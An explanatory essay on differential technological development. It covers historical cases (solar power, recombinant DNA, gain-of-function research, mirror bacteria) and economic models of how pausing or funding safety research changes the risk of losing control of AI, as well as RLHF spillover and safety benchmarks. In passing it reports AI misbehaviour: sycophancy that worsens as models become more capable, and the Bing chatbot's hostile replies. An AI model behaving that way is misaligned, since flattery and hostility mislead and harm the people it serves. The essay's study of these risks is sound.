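There is good evidence that research responds to incentives. Aghion and colleagues, in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied car industry patents across 80 countries. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous put the effect of a 10% rise in fuel prices at roughly 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and 5% fewer on combustion engines. Firms with more clean patents in the past were also more likely to produce new ones.

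Two other studies in their review use comparisons to help show what would have happened anyway. The European Union began charging large industrial plants for carbon emissions in 2005, but exempted plants below a certain size. Judging by similar firms whose plants were exempt, the scheme led firms with regulated plants to file about 30% more low-carbon patents. The Montreal Protocol, which has restricted ozone-destroying CFCs since 1989, led to a 400% increase in patents on CFC substitutes relative to similar molecules. The cheaper substitutes then made it easier for governments to agree on stricter limits. Even an incomplete restriction can therefore speed up protective technology, which is easy to overlook when banning and accelerating are treated as alternatives.

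These studies mostly count patents, though, and a patent may never become a product that anyone uses.

Markets supply some protective technologies without help. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which never really recovered after several crashes. Other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. He thinks this feedback works well when the customer bears an obvious and immediate risk, and badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on other people. Acemoglu finds a similar bias against prevention in medicine. A dollar spent on the preventive technologies in his sample gained about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on curative ones, but he estimates that firms mark up curative products by 170% and preventive ones by only 46%. Public money is likely to change the order most where private returns are poor.

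### Solar power

Solar power is the best-documented case of governments bringing forward a substitute. Kavlak and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied why the cost of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period, but that economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001.

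Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, the price halves after about 3.1 doublings. If the total volume grows by 15% a year, halving the price takes about 15 years, and if it grows by 30% a year, about eight. So a subsidy that increases sales can make solar power viable without subsidies sooner. The relationship may overstate the effect of subsidies, because lower prices also increase sales.

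According to MIT News, policies that stimulated market growth accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar modules. Taken literally, this means that a module whose cost fell from $100 to $3 would still have cost about $61 without those policies. But private demand or more research might have replaced some of the missing support, so the cost could have been lower than that. Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually, since people were already using it on satellites and in remote places. Public support made this happen sooner, most likely by many years, though nobody can say exactly how many.

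Solar modules became cheaper without a global agreement. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed solar producers a high price for 20 years, and its electricity customers paid to enlarge a market that lowered module prices for everybody. But solar power is an unusually favourable case because companies can make huge numbers of identical modules and improve them a little each time, which is not true of every protective technology.

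### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976.

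The moratorium delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months, and the rules that followed delayed some of them for longer. In the meantime, biologists developed a weakened strain of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Without the moratorium, the experiments would have gone ahead with fewer precautions.

The delay did little damage to the field. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the NIH rules did not cover, while a competing team at Harvard had to take its experiments on human DNA to a high-security laboratory in England. So the rules influenced who produced human insulin first and by what method, which is broadly consistent with Bostrom's reply to determinism.

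The case shows that scientists can delay their own work, but is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. The feared accidents did not happen, and regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience accumulated. Conditions also favoured a delay, because the researchers were few, they mostly depended on public money, and there was not yet an industry to resist them.

### Gain-of-function research

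Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often in order to learn which natural strains might become dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017. Francis Collins, the NIH director at the time, said that it halted 21 projects and that the NIH later let ten of them continue.

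The pause delayed about 11 projects by three years or more. In 2012, two laboratories had already published methods for making bird flu spread between ferrets, so the pause came too late to keep that knowledge from attackers. It also did not apply to private or foreign funders. Most of the halted projects would presumably have continued without the pause, but it is hard to say how much new knowledge they would have produced.

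During the pause, officials commissioned a study of risks and benefits and wrote a procedure for reviewing future proposals. This put a review procedure ahead of some experiments, but officials did not require a new vaccine or any other defence before the pause could end. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind while officials prepared a new policy.

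### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while the sugar in DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

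Thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that such bacteria would be safe. They estimated that the ability to create them was at least a decade away.

The warning about mirror bacteria has probably ended some early projects, but nobody can yet tell whether it has delayed the technology, because mirror bacteria would not exist today even without the warning. Its main effect so far may be that scientists began discussing a limit before anyone's company or career depended on crossing it.

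By Sandberg's criteria, the prospects for restraint are fairly good at present, because building a mirror cell would take a lot of money and skill, and few people need one. Restraint will become harder if the methods get cheaper. Some of the intermediate steps are also useful. The body breaks down mirror-image drugs slowly, and a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins, might help to manufacture them, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer.

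### Knowing which way to push

Even people who can change the order of technological advances may change it for the worse. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", the British scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. By the time the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. For instance, choosing another material would have been cheap when few buildings contained asbestos, but the diseases asbestos causes take decades to appear, and by then it was in buildings around the world.

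The dilemma is especially awkward for differential technological development because, if early leads compound, funders should act early, when they know least. But as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, Collingridge based his argument on the normal sequence, in which knowledge comes after widespread use. Some dangers are easier to anticipate, and Sandberg's conditions for foresight, such as gradual improvement or a risk that follows from a technology's defining feature, help identify them. For example, he thought it foreseeable that language models would enable new scams, because they extend abilities that earlier software already had.

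The reversed molecules that define mirror bacteria are also what would make them dangerous. The risk of recombinant DNA also seemed to follow from a defining feature, yet scientists overestimated that risk. People may be able to identify a possible danger from a technology's defining feature, but they can't judge from it how large the danger is.

Sandberg adds that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but less about what makes it safer. Nielsen's examples cast some doubt on this. Even a vaccine can serve as a weapon if one group has it and denies it to another. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate. Others regard geoengineering as a defence against climate change, though critics worry that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen finds it fairly easy to classify existing technologies, and gives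 flame-retardant building materials as a clear case of protection. The children's pyjamas treated with TRIS suggest that whether a flame retardant is protective can depend on the chemical.

Nielsen also suspects that people classify technologies according to the danger most on their minds. In 2002, when nanotechnology was widely feared, Bostrom counted superintelligence as a protection against it. Nielsen doubts that many people would agree today. A funder who acted on that view would have sped up AI to defend against self-replicating robots, which still do not exist.

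This is Nielsen's most damaging objection, because it applies to a careful author using the concept as intended. Nielsen is tempted to give up on long-range foresight and respond to problems only when they are imminent or well understood, though he does not settle on this. Waiting is risky if a defence takes longer to build than the warning allows. He suggests studying which past technologies had surprising effects, and wonders whether prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help evaluate risks.

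Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. Genus and Stirling reconsider this approach in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, in light of current debates about responsible innovation. The recombinant DNA rules were such a decision. When the danger turned out to be smaller than biologists had feared, regulators could relax the rules, and biologists could still do the experiments.

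## How much risk a change of order removes

To estimate the benefit of a better order, we need to add up danger over time. The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a short period, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a longer period gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is $P = 1 - e^{-H}$. For example, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to $H = 0.12$ over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe that year is about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier months.

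In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, such as having no defence against asteroids. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as creating the first superintelligence. Delay adds state risk and reduces step risk only if people use the time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this to AI. If AI arrives later, researchers have longer to work on alignment, but humanity is exposed to other dangers for longer, and another risky technology may arrive first.

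If other dangers carry a state risk of 0.1% a year and superintelligence carries a step risk of 10%, delaying superintelligence by ten years adds about one percentage point of state risk. In terms of survival, the delay is worthwhile only if ten years of preparation reduce the step risk to about 9% or less.

### Superintelligence, nanotechnology and uploading

Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, based on a comparison of their step risks. He reasoned that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whichever comes first. A superintelligence could help them survive the arrival of nanotechnology by advising on policy and speeding up development of the shield against replicators, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

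Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk, and that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk if people face it alone but only 5% if a superintelligence helps them. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%. This advantage disappears if rushing superintelligence leaves people less prepared for it and raises its risk to 41%.

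Bostrom allowed one main exception. Uploading means copying a human brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer, and nanotechnology would make this much easier. Anyone who thinks it important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI therefore has a reason to want nanotechnology first. In the same example, if uploading cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, having nanotechnology first would give a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of survival, better than 66.5%. The argument for putting superintelligence first therefore depends on how much each technology would reduce the risk from the other, which Bostrom did not try to estimate.

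### Earlier AI against all other dangers

In 2015 Nick Beckstead, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, attempted a rough estimate of how much risk a change of order removes, in a post on its blog titled *Differential technological development*. He started from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

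Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year. He also assumed that the other risks would become negligible once people had developed advanced AI safely. On these assumptions, having AI one year earlier removes 0.16 points of other risk. The benefit disappears if the haste raises AI risk from 5% to 5.16%, a proportional increase of 3.3%.

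He gave an illustration, not an estimate, of how much a lost year of preparation would raise AI risk. If 20 more years of safety research would halve AI risk from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds 0.125 percentage points on average. That is less than 0.16, so faster AI would make extinction slightly less likely. But if 15 years of research were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.167 points, and faster AI would make extinction slightly more likely. Nobody knows the productivity of safety research precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

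The answer is even more sensitive to the ratio of AI risk to all other risks. In the survey this ratio was 5 to 14, or about 0.36. The middle column of the table gives Beckstead's results for other ratios, and the last column extends his example about halving the risk.

| AI risk ÷ all other risk | Proportional rise in AI risk that cancels one year of earlier AI | Delay lowers total risk if research can halve AI risk within |
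|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.76% | 4 years |
| 0.3 | 3.92% | 13 years |
| 1 | 1.18% | 43 years |
| 3 | 0.39% | 128 years |
| 10 | 0.12% | 425 years |

In a comment on the post, Brian Tomasik put the ratio close to 10 and concluded from the calculation that speeding up AI was still inadvisable. Some later estimates of AI risk are also well above the survey's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. With the survey's 14% for other dangers, the ratio is about 1.8, and delay would lower total risk if research could halve AI risk within 76 years. This comparison is rough because a takeover is a broader outcome than extinction.

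Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's numbers and listed other weaknesses. The other risks are probably not spread evenly over the century. If nanotechnology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2045 does not shorten the time people face nanotechnology without AI, because AI would arrive first anyway. Advanced AI might also leave some dangers in place, since states could still use nuclear weapons. Both points reduce the benefit of speeding up AI. On the other hand, safety research might become more productive as AI advances, or run into diminishing returns, in which case some early years of preparation would help little.

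In 2015, the calculation was a reasonable challenge to the assumption that faster AI must be more dangerous. But for anyone who now thinks AI is at least as dangerous as everything else combined, the same calculation supports delay unless safety research is very unproductive.

### When faster progress lowers total risk

Economists have asked the same question about technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025, revised January 2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the premise that dangerous technologies already exist, so halting technological growth is not safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

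An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), sets out the reasoning in detail. Each level of technology $A$ has its own hazard $\delta(A)$, and the cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

$$H = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress, so faster progress means less time at each level of technology. For example, a dangerous range of levels might take 50 years to cross, with a hazard of 0.2% a year during the crossing and none afterward. The cumulative hazard would be 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe 9.5%. At twice the speed, the crossing would take 25 years and the chance would fall to 4.9%. If progress stopped halfway, the hazard would continue indefinitely, and the chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years would be 86%.

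This only works if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to hope that the hazard could fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. The hazard may therefore rise and later fall, as pollution often does when a country develops. But this requires governments to respond sensibly to the danger.

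The result is weaker for step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If progress requires ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 9.6% whether people do them in ten years or a hundred. Speed raises the total risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, perhaps because people take less care when they run many at once. According to a passage from the newer version that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, the safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

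2PM, a business publication, takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely. That does not follow, because a safest speed above zero may still be below the current one. Suppose that at today's speed humanity faces a cumulative state hazard of 0.10 and a cumulative step hazard of 0.05, and that the cumulative step hazard rises in proportion to speed. At $v$ times today's speed, the total is

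$$H(v) = \frac{0.10}{v} + 0.05\,v$$

This is lowest at $v = 1.41$, so people should speed up by about 40%. With the two hazards swapped, it is lowest at $v = 0.71$, so they should slow down by about 30%.

A more important limitation for differential technological development is that the favourable result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard is $A_t x_t$. The dangerous technology grows as $A_t = (1+t)^k$, while safety tools and policies improve on their own schedule and scale the hazard down by $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$. For $k$ below 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is $1/(1-k)$. With $k = 0.5$ it is 2, and humanity's chance of survival is 14%. With $k = 0.8$ it is 5, and the chance is 0.7%. Once $k$ reaches 1, the cumulative hazard is infinite and nobody survives in the long run. Speeding up the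 safety measures along with the technology would have helped instead.

### Safety research against capabilities

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applied this kind of accounting to AI in four papers from November 2026. They describe a company that builds the most advanced AI systems and divides its compute, meaning its chips and data centres, among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan considers the period from the point when AI fully automates software engineering to the point when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 during this period, which takes 18 months if nobody slows it down. Safety knowledge, $S$, is a stock that safety research adds to. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its monthly hazard is

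$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The term $h(F)$ is the state hazard from operating a system of capability $F$ for a month. The term $k(F)$ is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress, $\dot{F}$, gives the step hazard per month. Safety knowledge, $S$, scales down both hazards, and adding 0.69 to $S$ halves them because $e^{-0.69}$ is about one half. Adding up $\lambda$ over the whole period gives $H$, and the probability of a catastrophe is again $P = 1 - e^{-H}$.

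At full speed, Gan sets the probability of a catastrophe at 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of $H = \ln 4 = 1.386$. If the company instead freezes capability at the start for a year while its safety research continues at the usual 5% of compute, that year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356 in Gan's main scenario. The cumulative hazard falls to 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493, and the probability of a catastrophe falls to 39%. The existing system is also slightly dangerous during the year, which adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard and brings the probability to 40%.

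The 40% and the 75% are both assumptions, though, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its 40% was a guess about the risk if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that policy as equivalent to a year's pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match the 40%. If a year of safety research multiplied later hazard by 0.6 instead, the probability would fall only to about 57%. If researchers learned nothing during the year, it would rise to 76%, because waiting would add state hazard and no protection. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so the equations cannot show which case is closest to the truth.

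A slowdown can increase risk if it doesn't produce useful safety research. In another of Gan's cases, a rule cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of compute and lengthens the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research is completely unproductive, the rule raises the probability of a catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### Why early safety research buys more

The same year of safety research does less good if it comes later. Let $A$ now stand for the cumulative hazard still ahead, $m$ for the safety knowledge gained per month and $w$ for the monthly hazard of the existing system while capability is frozen. The net benefit of a month's pause is approximately $mA - w$. At the start, almost all the hazard is still ahead and the existing system is fairly safe. Later, there is less hazard left to prevent and the existing system is much more dangerous.

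In the main scenario, capability passes its halfway point after about 15 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three. Applying Gan's formulas to three dates gives these results:

| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead | Monthly gain from research | Monthly cost of waiting | Probability of catastrophe with a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 40% |
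| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | 90% |

A pause in month 17 makes a catastrophe more likely than no pause at all. Pausing starts to increase the risk at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if the company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety during the pause.

Waiting might be better if safety researchers learn more from stronger systems, or if what they learn from weak systems does not apply to strong ones. Gan tested both possibilities. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, starting immediately is still best. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as capability rises from 0 to 1, the best start moves only to month 2.1, with a negligible gain. When both are true, the best start is month 9.2, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%. These results assume that early systems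 are much less dangerous than later ones. If today's systems were already nearly as dangerous as their successors, waiting would add more risk.

The table also assumes that compute stops growing during the pause. If it keeps growing, a pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even when researchers learn nothing, because the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This figure assumes that a rushed step is no riskier than a slow one. If it is riskier, using the compute built up during the pause (the "overhang") to catch up quickly could add more risk than the pause removed.

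### What more safety compute can achieve

A company can also do more safety research without delaying capabilities, by serving its customers less. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, this lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from the company's services during the 18 months. If the original risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Gan describes the choice between safety and capability research as a quantitative form of differential technological development. This policy uses only the accelerating half of Bostrom's strategy.

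Timing accounts for a good part of the gain. If the company raises the safety share of its compute from 5% to a constant 14.8%, the risk falls only to 58%. For the same loss to customers, it can lower the risk to 51% by starting with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returning to 5% by the time capability is halfway. Early research works better because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all of the later danger. It also takes less from customers, because early services are worth less to them when the company has less compute and weaker systems.

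Even with this timing, about two thirds of the original risk remains, partly because extra safety compute has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the usual learning comes from studying the systems the company already operates, which needs no dedicated compute. Putting all compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

The extra safety compute could come from capability research instead of customers. This slows capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also prolongs exposure to the state hazard and makes customers wait longer for better systems. When customers give up 11.5% of services, also cutting capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. When they give up 69%, cutting capability research as well can lower the risk from 30% to 21%, because taking still more compute from customers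 would mean a large loss for them. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard less than compute taken from customers, because the added exposure outweighs the extra learning.

Gan also studies a much more drastic policy called "learn-then-replay". The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, so capability stands still. It then follows the full-speed path one year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken 50% of its compute a year earlier takes 12.5%. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

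Gan designed learn-then-replay for a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed about 5% a month and that no capability will arrive more than a year late. The regulator must make these promises without knowing how productive safety research will be. Without safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario, a threshold Gan calls the policy's productivity bound. At that threshold, the probability of a catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

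If the regulator can rule out productivity below the main scenario's, a version that gives up fewer services is enough. It has 7.5 months of learning, gives up 4.1% of five-year services and also leaves a risk of about 8%. If productivity might be below 57% of the assumed level, no policy can guarantee both promises. Better evidence about safety research would therefore help a regulator judge which promises are realistic and how many services they would give up.

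The 8% depends heavily on safety knowledge carrying over from weak systems to strong ones. Researchers spend the first year studying a system much less capable than the ones their work is supposed to make safe. If half of their knowledge becomes useless by the end, learn-then-replay can no longer keep both promises at the productivity Gan assumes. The calculations also assume that the danger ends when capability reaches 1, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If that is wrong, the 8% leaves out any later risk.

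### Competing companies and countries

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how fast to go. Each gains from being first but bears only part of the danger it creates. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk. If a common rule held them all to the same share of capability research, set at the level best for the three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4%. Requiring each company to put 25% of its compute into safety research, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only to 54%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

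These figures depend on the same unmeasured productivity of safety research and on an assumption about how strongly the companies compete. Gan set this strength so that racing companies would put half of their compute into capability research. The 18 months are therefore also an input, and only the 69 months are a result.

Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs about a year to catch up, because it has been learning much of what it knows from the leader. While the follower keeps racing, a cap on monthly hazard in the leading country can lower that country's risk but raise the world's, because the cap slows the leader mostly towards the end and lets the follower catch up when both countries' systems are highly capable.

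Compute keeps growing while both countries pause, so as the pause goes on, a country that secretly resumed would overtake the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to them. If they also commit to matching amounts of safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last about 25 months, because the pause then reduces the danger more and cheating becomes less attractive.

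## Which AI research counts as safety research

In Gan's main scenario, safety research and capability research are separate activities, but many real projects contribute to both. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may prevent accidents, and it also makes the model better at its tasks. A safety project's capability spillover is the amount by which it also makes AI systems more capable. Differential technological development is about relative timing, so anyone judging a safety project has to compare how much it advances safety with how much it advances capabilities.

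Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 60 months and adequate safeguards in 72, leaving a 12-month gap. The table shows how three hypothetical research projects would change that gap.

| Project | Safeguards arrive sooner by | Capability arrives sooner by | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better instruction-following | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Better error detection | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |
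| Better resistance to misuse | 2 months | none | 10 months |

The work on instruction-following is useful safety research because it brings safeguards six months sooner, but it makes the order worse because it brings capabilities eight months sooner. Its ratio of safety progress to capability progress is 6/8 = 0.75, and any ratio below 1 widens the gap. Error detection has a ratio of 3, so it narrows the gap. It also does more good than the work on misuse, which doesn't advance capabilities but improves safety less. Funders can use the ratio to tell whether a project helps, but they also need to know how large its effects are.

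Spillover also depends on what other people would have done. If a rival would have found the same improvement in instruction-following two months later, the project brings the capability forward by at most two months, and the gap falls to eight months. But the same correction applies to the benefit. If somebody else would have developed the safeguard one month later, the project brings the safeguard forward by at most one month, and with both corrections the gap is 13 months.

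### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At this stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often continue that way. Developers usually begin by training it on good answers that people have written. They then have the model write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. From many such comparisons they train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts people's choices:

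$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps its writing from changing too much. People can therefore teach the model what they want without defining it, and they need to judge only a small share of its answers.

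A model that does what people ask and rarely insults them is closer to what its developers intend and much easier to sell. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. It quickly became the most successful AI product up to that time.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before trying the basic solution and seeing where it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, use the same components. In response to the concern that RLHF sped up AI development, he argued that it mattered little to profits at the time, that simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it anyway. He guessed that all his work on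 RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He added that people who defended RLHF as inevitable had been telling him that their own work on it made a difference. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

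Their estimates were closer than this suggests. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his numbers RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. It therefore improved the order only if it brought safety forward by more than that. Neither of them estimated the safety benefit in weeks, so the ratio of safety benefit to acceleration can't be calculated from their figures.

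In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka also concluded from this case that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. The case is some evidence against Christiano's claim that simpler methods worked nearly as well, but it depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained one system.

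Christiano also thought the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models. The methods that were supposed to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and only started working on later models. He had underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. This was a mistake about timing, which differential technological development requires people to judge.

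The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains more broadly that alignment research has mostly solved the problem of building a product people will pay for. This fairly describes what RLHF achieved commercially. But much of the spillover that Habryka described came from launching a popular product, and OpenAI could have used RLHF in safety experiments without launching one.

### What safety benchmarks measure

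Researchers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks. If developers can raise a model's score on a safety benchmark just by making the model bigger, a higher score does not show that safety has gained on capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studies how often this happens. The title is the paper's term for presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety.

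The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, served as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by safety, with higher safety scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

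| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving conversational answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
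| Expressing the right amount of confidence | Calibration error | 20% |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards ("jailbreaks") | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. The high figure for MT-Bench fits the history of RLHF, since people tend to prefer answers from more capable models.

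Small differences in how researchers score a test can decide the result. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a calibration error to a second term, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, where lower is better, and the difference is entirely due to accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error alone had a 20% correlation.

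Ren and colleagues also collected plausible arguments for and against many areas of safety research, and found that these arguments were poor predictors of the correlations. For example, performance on tests of resistance to older kinds of adversarial text mostly rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not, even though the two sound like the same property.

These correlations compare finished models, so they do not measure the spillover from a research project. A researcher can improve a model's Brier score by correcting its confidence, without making it any more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept this, but doubt that people will keep comparing equally capable models once a benchmark becomes popular. Their results still help in choosing problems. If larger models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on sycophancy, which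 got worse as models became more capable.

Those models are now old, but newer work finds similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. One widely reported bias test, BBQ, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text does not say. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The test's accuracy score tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other tests of bias.

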